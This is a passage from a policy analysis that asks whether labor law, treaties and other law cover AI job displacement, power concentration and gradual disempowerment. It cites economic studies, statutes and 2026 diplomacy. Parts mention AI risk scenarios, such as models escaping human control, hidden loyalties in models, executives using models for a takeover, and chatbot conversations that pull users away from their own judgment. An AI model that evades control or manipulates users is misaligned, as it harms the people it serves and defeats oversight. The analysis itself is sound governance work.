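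Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that AI caused the gap. In a version of the comparison that starts in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for graduates may hide a real effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. They also note that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

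The main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested both explanations on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The two causes are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. When each is considered alone, exposure that is two standard deviations higher predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of an occupation's new hires. When the two were considered together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable.

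When the Stanford researchers controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap they had found fell only from 18 points to 15. The two papers measure different things, though. One counts young people in work up to June 2026, and the other measures how new hires divide between junior and senior staff up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

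The timing is some evidence against AI as the cause of the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Only 3.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America, a research group that blames other causes for graduates' troubles. That survey counts firms, so a few large employers that adopt AI early barely change the figure, and it doesn't show what any firm did with its staff. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees work less often in jobs exposed to AI.

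AI does not appear to have caused widespread job loss in the United States by mid-2026, but it is unclear how much of the decline in entry-level hiring is due to AI. A law that covers only dismissals would not address that decline, whatever its cause.

### When an employer must give notice

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires 60 days' written notice of certain job cuts. It covers employers with 100 or more full-time employees, according to a California Legislature analysis. They must give notice if, within 30 days, they:

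- lay off at least 500 workers at one site;
- lay off 50 to 499 workers who make up at least 33% of the site's workforce; or
- close a site, or a unit within it, and so end at least 50 jobs.

If a company dismisses 200 of the 1,000 full-time workers at a site in one month because AI now does their work, federal law does not require notice unless the 200 made up a unit that the company closed. The dismissals fall below both of the other thresholds for notice, which are 500 workers and 33% of the site (330 workers here).

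Now suppose the site dismisses nobody but stops replacing the 15% of workers who leave each year. The workforce falls to 850 after one year, about 723 after two and about 614 after three. The site has lost about 386 jobs, almost twice as many as in the first case, and no notice law applies.

| Law | 200 workers dismissed in a month | 386 jobs lost by not replacing leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | No notice, unless a unit closes | No notice |
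| California's WARN Act | 60 days' notice | No notice |
| EU directive on collective redundancies | Consultation, notice to a public authority and normally a 30-day wait | No duty |

California's law applies to sites with 75 or more workers and counts any layoff of 50 or more within 30 days. The EU directive has even lower thresholds and also requires employers to consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. Another EU directive requires larger employers to inform and consult their staff about how employment is likely to develop, which might include a hiring stop. Neither directive lets workers block the employer's decision.

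Notice gives people time to look for another job. But the federal Labor Department does not enforce the WARN Act, so workers who get no notice have to sue, usually for no more than 60 days' pay and benefits.

California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires employers that already have to give notice of job losses to say whether AI or other automation replaced the jobs "in whole or in substantial part". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires the notice to give the number of workers, their occupations, the functions that the employer will automate and the type of technology. The state must publish summaries. The duty begins on January 1, 2027.

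Earlier drafts went much further. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that the bill began with 90 days' notice for as few as 25 workers, and a right for displaced workers to bid first for other jobs at the company. Until late in the process, it also required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The bill now has none of these provisions and instead requires the state to report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. That report may include advice on a notice for hiring stops. The deleted duty to report hiring stops would have applied only when an employer permanently ended hiring for a position, so a company that cut its intake of graduates by half would have owed no notice.

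California may make more changes. In May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend updates to the state's WARN Act within 180 days, according to StateScoop. The order put no immediate duty on private employers (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

### Unions, benefits and robot bosses

A union can bargain over job cuts before they happen. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for almost five months and won limits on AI, including a rule that studios can't make a writer use it. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won limits on port automation in their 2025 contract. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the law doesn't require bargaining over every decision. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a company could close part of its business for purely economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, although it had to bargain over the effects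 on workers, including severance pay. Whether a company must bargain over a decision to automate depends on the facts. A union also has little reason to fight for job applicants who have never been members.

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a dismissed worker's pay, typically less than half, for up to 26 weeks in most states. People need recent earnings to qualify, so a graduate who can't find a first job gets nothing. The tax that funds the insurance also makes hiring freezes cheaper than layoffs, because an employer's rate generally rises when its former workers claim benefits. The company that dismissed 200 people will probably pay more tax in later years, while the company that left 386 jobs empty will not.

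California's other new law, SB 947, concerns how employers choose whom to fire. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, from July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must check the result against other evidence. For example, the check could show that a worker whom the software flagged as chronically absent was on protected leave. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

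SB 947 doesn't protect a claims clerk whose manager decides to have AI do the whole department's work, because a person made that decision. It doesn't cover hiring either. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that did, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Employers' power over wages

Competition law protects workers as sellers of their labor. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies that had agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the merger of the publishers Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster because it would probably have reduced authors' advances for expected bestsellers.

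These cases help when employers collude or merge, and would also help if rival employers used shared software to hold wages down together. But if each insurer decides for itself that software is cheaper than clerks, the cases don't help. Clerks' wages might fall just as far, but no employer would have restrained competition.

Competition law could even prevent the insurers from limiting job losses by agreeing to automate slowly, much as it could prevent AI developers from agreeing to slow down for safety. Unions have more freedom to coordinate, because antitrust law largely exempts collective bargaining, including bargaining with a whole group of employers. Hollywood's writers used that exemption to get one set of AI rules for all the main studios.

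In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers on what to demand from others. A small coal company had claimed that the union agreed with the large operators not to oppose rapid mechanization and to impose wages that small mines couldn't afford. A union and the biggest insurers could therefore agree to limit automation at those insurers, but the union couldn't promise them that it would force the same limits on smaller competitors.

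### Proposals for reporting, insurance and taxes

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report to the Labor Department their AI-related layoffs and the jobs they left unfilled because of AI. The proposal would cover the second site in the example. But the company would have to say why it left each job unfilled, and it may not know or may not want to say. Some employers will blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, since that sounds better to investors, and others will avoid mentioning AI. A simpler duty to report hires by age and occupation would leave the question of cause to researchers.

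Anthropic's economic framework goes further. Whatever happens, Amodei's company wants better statistics and a benefits system that can expand quickly. Its other measures depend on how bad unemployment gets:

- **About 5%.** The government would offer training grants, wage insurance and incentives for firms that keep and retrain their staff. More people could have publicly supported investment accounts, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies.
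- **About 10%.** The priority would be larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the worst-hit industries and for basic needs, alongside the incentives to slow displacement.
- **Unprecedented unemployment.** Tax-funded income support might take the form of a basic income, a national investment fund or shares for the public.

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for these steps. In ADP's data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell only 1.9%, much less than their employment in exposed jobs, because other occupations took on more of them. Someone who trained as an analyst and now works in a warehouse counts as employed. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labor's share of national income, but it doesn't tie its scenarios to any of them.

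Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own plan. Most of the plan would help people after they lose work, which leaves AI companies free to keep selling. Letting millions of accounts hold AI shares would also create more buyers for those shares. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing. However, the company has pledged $350 million for research and fellowships and says it would help pay for the measures it recommends. The plan could be sensible despite the company's self-interest, but legislators should get a second estimate of who would pay for it.

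If a clerk who earned $60,000 finds work at $40,000, wage insurance that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year. The United States ran a small version for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to imports, but the Labor Department stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Workers never qualified solely because a machine had replaced them. Because wage insurance is based on a previous wage, it too leaves out people looking for their first job.

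Taxes could raise money for such programs and change what employers choose. A US employer pays 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most wages, or $4,590 a year for the $60,000 clerk, and pays neither tax on software that does the same work. Cutting that tax would make people cheaper to employ, but it would lower revenue when falling wages were already reducing it. A tax on AI companies' profits is easier to collect, but much of the gain may go to their customers, such as the insurer that no longer pays its clerks. A tax on income from capital would reach both the AI companies and their customers, but it would also fall on a great deal of investment unrelated to AI.

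Under public equity, the state would own shares in AI companies and pay the public dividends. Alaska has done something similar with oil money since 1982. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). One serious problem is that the state would earn more when the companies it regulates grow faster. Legislators could give non-voting shares to an independent fund, but officials would still know that a strict safety rule might reduce the public's dividends.

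### Whether this is ordinary economic change

Employers have replaced workers with machines for more than two centuries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier waves of technology led to continued employment and rising real wages. People who see AI the same way can also point out that total employment has kept growing. On their view, a developer is no more responsible for a clerk's lost job than the maker of a spreadsheet is. If remote work is the cause of the trouble, employers can fix much of it by training juniors better. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls this "a much more manageable problem" than widespread displacement by AI.

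Like developers' lack of control, this is a good reason not to make them prevent job loss. But existing law may still be inadequate, because ordinary economic change can also do lasting harm. Many American towns that lost factories to Chinese imports after 2000 had not recovered more than ten years later. Growth in the total number of jobs also doesn't help much if the jobs that disappear are the ones in which beginners learn a profession.

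The argument is weakest against a duty to share data. The Stanford researchers found that young people's employment fell where customers mainly used AI to automate tasks, and held up where they used it to assist with them. This finding, the paper's most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs, relies on figures about Claude use that Anthropic publishes voluntarily. Anthropic could stop publishing them, and they don't cover the use of its rivals' models. A California Assembly analysis of SB 951 found that policymakers lack reliable data on when automation contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. The Warwick researchers also want detailed data on workplace use of AI, to separate its effects from those of remote work. People on both sides of the dispute would therefore benefit from the reporting duty that Anthropic supports. The reports could sort tasks by occupation without naming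 customers, but statistics agencies would still have to match them with payroll records to find out whether jobs disappeared.

### What the coverage test finds

| Question | A dismissed worker | A person nobody hires |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Partly: laws regulate notice and unfair selection, but rarely the decision to automate | No, unless the employer discriminates |
| Actor | Yes, though smaller employers often escape notice laws | No duty binds the employer |
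| Authority | Good for benefits, weak on whether AI was the cause | Weak: no agency learns why a vacancy disappeared |
| Case | Yes, for missing notice or benefits | No, unless the employer discriminates |
| Timing | Too late to save most jobs, but soon enough to replace some income | Poor: a lost start in a career is hard to make up |
| Remedy | Partial pay for some months | General welfare at most |
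| Independence | Yes, in most cases | Yes, but it has no rule to enforce |

US law partly covers labor displacement. It provides short-term income to dismissed workers who have worked long enough to claim benefits. That protection suits a temporary shock, after which they find similar work. It does not adequately protect people who never get a first job or whose next job pays much less, and it does not address a permanent fall in the demand for labor. EU law gives workers more say before a mass dismissal, but its redundancy rules also don't apply when employers simply stop hiring.

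Congress and the states could close most of the gap with ordinary taxing and spending laws, which would require only money from developers. To get the data, they need developers to cooperate or a law that compels them to.

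## Whether treaties and international bodies cover these risks

A country that taxes AI companies to support displaced workers may drive those companies abroad, and a country that slows its developers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Governments usually use treaties for such problems. A treaty needs the consent of the states whose conduct matters. It also needs a defined object, such as a weapon or a chemical, so that everyone can tell a breach from permitted conduct. The parties need a way to verify each other's compliance, and a state that cheats must face a consequence it cares about.

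### Two weapons treaties

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they haven't. Inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare the results with the state's own records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, so inspectors know how small a discrepancy they have to detect. If a state breaks the rules, the agency can report the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

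The nuclear inspection system sometimes fails. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium figures, but they couldn't make it comply. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of staff for nearly 20 years afterward. States later negotiated a draft agreement on inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose companies' secrets. Biological work is also hard to inspect because the equipment that makes vaccines can make weapons. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

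Inspectors could check a limit on the size of AI training runs somewhat as they check nuclear programs. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centers use a great deal of power, so inspectors could count the chips and check how they are used. The risks that developer safety duties leave out are harder to inspect for than biological weapons. The same model can help a minister draft a budget and pick out disloyal officials, and counting chips would not show which it was doing. Statistics can show job losses, but there is no agreed way to tell a treaty breach from an ordinary business decision.

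### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States and ten other non-members took part in the negotiations. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty covers the whole life of an AI system, and its parties must ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. The text specifically mentions the separation of powers and judicial independence. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports that states must also protect people's ability to take part in public debate.

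These duties come closer to addressing power concentration than anything else in a binding AI treaty, and the duty on public debate touches on gradual disempowerment. The convention has no rules on job loss.

The convention's exceptions remove much of its protection. Public bodies, and companies acting for them, must follow its rules. For all other companies, each state may either apply the same rules or choose "other appropriate measures", so the treaty might require little of a developer whose chief executive is plotting a takeover. The convention doesn't cover national defense. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and an executive plotting a takeover could claim that exemption.

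The parties to the convention report to one another at a conference, and each must set up independent domestic oversight. The convention does not create inspectors or a court.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It then binds only those that have ratified it, which anyone relying on the convention can check in the Council of Europe's published list. The United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and the EU have all signed, according to Newsbeast, but signing alone does not bind them. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101 for the EU to join, with 74 abstentions, but Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the EU's member governments still had to give final approval. When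 North Macedonia signed, its government planned a legal analysis before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

### Human rights and labor treaties

Older human rights treaties don't mention AI but apply to what governments do with it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, with more than 170 parties, protects privacy, free expression and the right to vote in genuine elections. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country lets individuals complain to the committee of experts that monitors the covenant, and the committee's findings are not enforceable.

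The European Court of Human Rights is much stronger, but an international court depends on governments wanting to remain members in good standing. Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, challenged the system that gave Russia's security service direct access to phone calls. In 2015, nine years after he applied, the court let him sue without proof that anyone had listened to his own calls, which the American plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked, and ruled in his favor. Within weeks, Russia passed a law that let its Constitutional Court declare such judgments unenforceable, and in 2022 the Council of Europe expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

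The main international body for labor displacement is the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and unions negotiate conventions. Its 1982 convention on dismissal requires employers to have a valid reason, but the operational needs of the business count as one. An insurer could therefore dismiss its clerks because software is cheaper, though it would have to inform and consult their representatives. A 1964 convention commits governments to an active policy of full employment. It is the only one of these rules that covers people who are never hired, but it is so general that a government with high youth unemployment could claim to comply. The United States has ratified neither convention.

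The ILO's newest work here concerns platform work, such as food delivery arranged through an app. In June 2025 its annual conference decided to write a binding convention and an accompanying recommendation, with the final text scheduled for June 2026. The drafts would require platforms to tell workers how automated systems affect them and to provide human review of decisions such as account suspensions. Like California's law on automated dismissals, these rules do nothing for people whose work has been automated. An ILO convention also binds only the states that ratify it, so analysts will need to check both the adopted text and the ratifications.

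In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel released its first thematic brief on September 21, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Both bodies can consider AI's social and economic effects, including all three excluded risks, but neither covers military AI or can tell a government what to do. The panel could help by agreeing on what to measure.

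### The agreements and proposals of late 2026

Most of the recent diplomacy concerns the listed risks. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21. They want companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

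The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI models is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The organizers chose not to ask for a slowdown. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, said he was worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the lethal use of autonomous systems (InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026).

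Some of them joined a second text on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration's most useful promise for the excluded risks is a confidential channel for whistleblowers who report "systemic risks". It doesn't define the term, so an employee who discovered a takeover plan might be able to use the channel.

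The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have dealt with each other directly. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Bessent said on November 10 that each side could use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents, and that they expected to compare ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

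According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the two presidents agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. Such an agreement would bear on power concentration, but even on Bessent's account, a leader could keep it by having one loyal officer approve the decisions of a thousand drones.

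Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has the most ambitious plan. On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Its four guardrails are that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts check them, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Jobs are not among the guardrails, though Burnham has told the UN that AI will disrupt them (The Journal, *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, 2026). The G20 would sign the compact in November 2027, but Burnham himself thinks waiting until then would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

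Before that, Geneva will host an AI summit in June 2027. Its agenda could still change.

Unlike a treaty, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence needed no foreign consent. It is a voluntary promise to the US government, signed by six US companies on September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its reported subjects include none of the risks that developer safety duties leave out, but a truly independent auditor or committee might notice a chief executive misusing the company's models.

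| Text | Status | Excluded risks it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Power concentration and, slightly, gradual disempowerment |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Binds its parties | Power concentration in part, through privacy and elections |
| ILO conventions | Bind states that ratify | Labor displacement in part |
| UN panel and dialogue | Advisory | All three could fit their broad mandate |
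| Leaders' call for an agency | Not binding | None |
| Paris Declaration | Not binding | None |
| US–China understandings | Details mostly unpublished | None by name |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary and domestic | None reported |

Nearly all the texts of late 2026 include a promise to keep AI under human control. Human control is a sensible aim if the danger is a model that escapes, but it would have changed nothing in the Apex story.

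### Two draft treaties

Private groups have published drafts that go much further. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, and stop research that advances toward superintelligence. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement is meant to prevent loss of control, misuse and war between states.

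The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which campaigners drafted in 2023, would also cap computing power and set up a commission to monitor compliance. It would add a joint safety laboratory and give members access to AI systems that are safe enough to share.

Neither draft's main obligations concern jobs or the power of the people who run the permitted systems. Both would slow the excluded risks by slowing AI, but they would also give a few governments, or the managers of one laboratory, control over the most capable systems that remained. Those managers would need oversight, and a safety treaty that does not address power concentration could fail to provide it. The drafts are strongest on verification, and their main weakness is that they depend on governments' consent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that the political will for its agreement does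 not yet exist.

### Whose consent the treaties need

The main objection to relying on treaties is that the governments best placed to concentrate power with AI are the ones that would have to agree to limits. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither government endorsed the leaders' call or the Paris Declaration. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi called for coordination on security risks, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports, but a government that already watches its citizens closely is unlikely to accept inspections of its surveillance.

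Even democratic leaders may refuse limits because they fear a rival. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A treaty that both countries could sign would have to satisfy people in each government who think this way.

Governments sometimes bind themselves by treaty. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik studied the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights and found that new democracies, such as Italy, wanted binding enforcement more than established ones, such as Britain. The new democracies feared that a future government might abolish democracy, and they wanted outside judges in place first. A government that expects to lose an election might accept limits on AI surveillance for the same reason, but a government that feels sure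 of staying in power lacks this incentive.

A second reply is that other countries don't need American or Chinese consent to set conditions on what companies sell them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a Project Syndicate article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members should let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies test models before release and accept independent audits. They also want these countries to agree on red lines before the Geneva summit. The Montreal Protocol on ozone used similar pressure by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out.

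Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, including $12 billion (30%) from the coalition's markets. If audits cost $500 million, it will accept them to keep that revenue. The coalition could also demand measures relevant to the excluded risks, such as audits for hidden loyalties, logs of who uses unreleased models, and figures on the tasks customers automate.

But market access gives the coalition no leverage over a chief executive who expects to control a government, or over an agency that uses AI for surveillance and sells nothing. Its members would also risk cutting their own firms off from the best models if they refused access.

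The United States can also retaliate. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large companies. In 2025 Congress considered a tax on investors from countries that applied the minimum tax to American firms, and the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt US-based groups. That precedent is discouraging for an international tax on AI companies to support displaced workers, but less so for audits, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted in principle.

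### The coverage test for treaties

| Question | A government that represses its people | Company leaders who capture a state | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Yes, through privacy and political rights | Partly, under the Council of Europe convention | Partly: dismissals and employment policy |
| Actor | Only governments that have joined | States only, not the company | Governments only, which must then regulate employers |
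| Authority | Judges or expert committees, without inspectors | Weak, since states report on themselves | ILO experts review governments' reports |
| Case | Good in Europe, almost none in the US or China | Poor | Unions can complain to the ILO, but a graduate nobody hires can't |
| Timing | Poor: cases can take years | Poor | Poor |
| Remedy | Binding judgments in Europe, opinions elsewhere | None once the leaders control the state | Recommendations |
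| Independence | Good, but the government has to obey | No: the captured state would represent itself | Good |

Treaties partly cover repression with AI, by limiting government surveillance in countries that accept the European Court of Human Rights and carry out its rulings. For people in the United States and China, treaties cover such repression in name only. They also cover the capture of a state by company leaders in name only, because the convention that comes closest to covering it binds states and leaves them wide discretion over private companies. For job loss, the ILO conventions add some protection against sudden dismissal in countries that have ratified them, but no right a person could enforce if employers stop hiring.

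A treaty covers a risk in a given country only if it is in force and that country has joined. None of the proposals of late 2026 meets that standard. Conditions on market access come closest to being usable soon, but they are domestic laws that impose duties on developers. A middle power that adopts them is therefore imposing a developer duty on companies based abroad, rather than finding an alternative to one.

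## Whether any law covers gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest argument that gradual disempowerment could happen. It has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need their work and thinking, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it.
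3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently, and may even struggle to stay alive.

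The argument depends mostly on its second step. A factory owner who mistreats skilled workers loses them, a newspaper that nobody reads closes, and a ruler who needs soldiers and taxes has to keep enough people willing to supply them. None of this requires kindness or a statute. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Culture depends on people's attention as well as their work. Until recently, a song needed a person to write it and other people to like it. AI can now write songs, recommend them and discuss them with listeners. A company that earns money for each hour people spend on its companion app has a reason to keep them talking, whether or not the conversation does them any good.

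The fifth step is that one system may not correct another's failures. Voters normally use the state to restrain companies, and journalists expose wrongdoing by both. But suppose an AI company pays a large part of a country's taxes and supplies most of its news. The government then has a financial reason to leave the company alone, and voters learn about the arrangement through the company's products. State income support could replace lost wages, but it would make people more dependent on that same government.

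*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results. That claim is far from certain. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* that switching Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on their political polarization. But three months is short, and the experiment could not show what happens when everyone's feed changes.

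*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, provides some direct evidence about chatbots. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might lose touch with reality, adopt judgments that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users rated such conversations more highly than others. The paper also suggests that values could drift before AI replaces anyone. If people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who don't, the AI's values may shape important work even though a person's name is on it.

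80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that all this could happen even if developers prevented their systems from seeking power. A safety law that lists loss of control therefore doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, at least where "loss of control" means a model evading its developer.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the income they generate. They regard such restrictions as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies and countries, the more they gain by getting around it.

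### How much of a government's money comes from wages

Tax is the easiest part of the argument to check because the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the relevant figures. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), taxes averaged 33.7% of GDP in 2023, including 8.8 percentage points from social security contributions and 0.5 from payroll taxes. Separate OECD (2025) figures for 29 countries put income tax on employees' pay at 6.0% of GDP. These three sources add up to about 15% of GDP, or 45% of all tax revenue. The estimate is rough because the samples of countries differ and some contributions come from the self-employed.

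If wages make up half of GDP, which is roughly typical for rich countries, then taxes on wages worth 15% of GDP take 15 ÷ 50 = 30% of wages. The OECD found that a single worker on average pay faced a tax burden of 35.1% of employment costs in 2025 (The Irish Times, *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries*, 2026). The 30% estimate fits with that finding, since low earners and parents usually pay less.

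The example next assumes that the wage share falls and the lost wages become profits. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues note in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most OECD countries tax labor significantly more than capital, so the example uses a 15% tax rate for the extra profits. It also assumes that all other revenue stays the same share of GDP.

| Percentage of GDP | Wages at 50% | Wages at 40% | Wages at 10% |
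|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Tax on the extra profits | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| All other taxes | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Total revenue | 33.7 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 45% | 37% | 11% |

Even the extreme case would not necessarily bankrupt a government. If AI made the economy 22% larger, 27.7% of the new GDP would be worth as much as 33.7% of the old one. Governments can also change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that the main tax burden will have to move away from labor. They propose relying more on consumption taxes at first, and later perhaps taxing AI systems directly, once those systems themselves use a growing share of resources.

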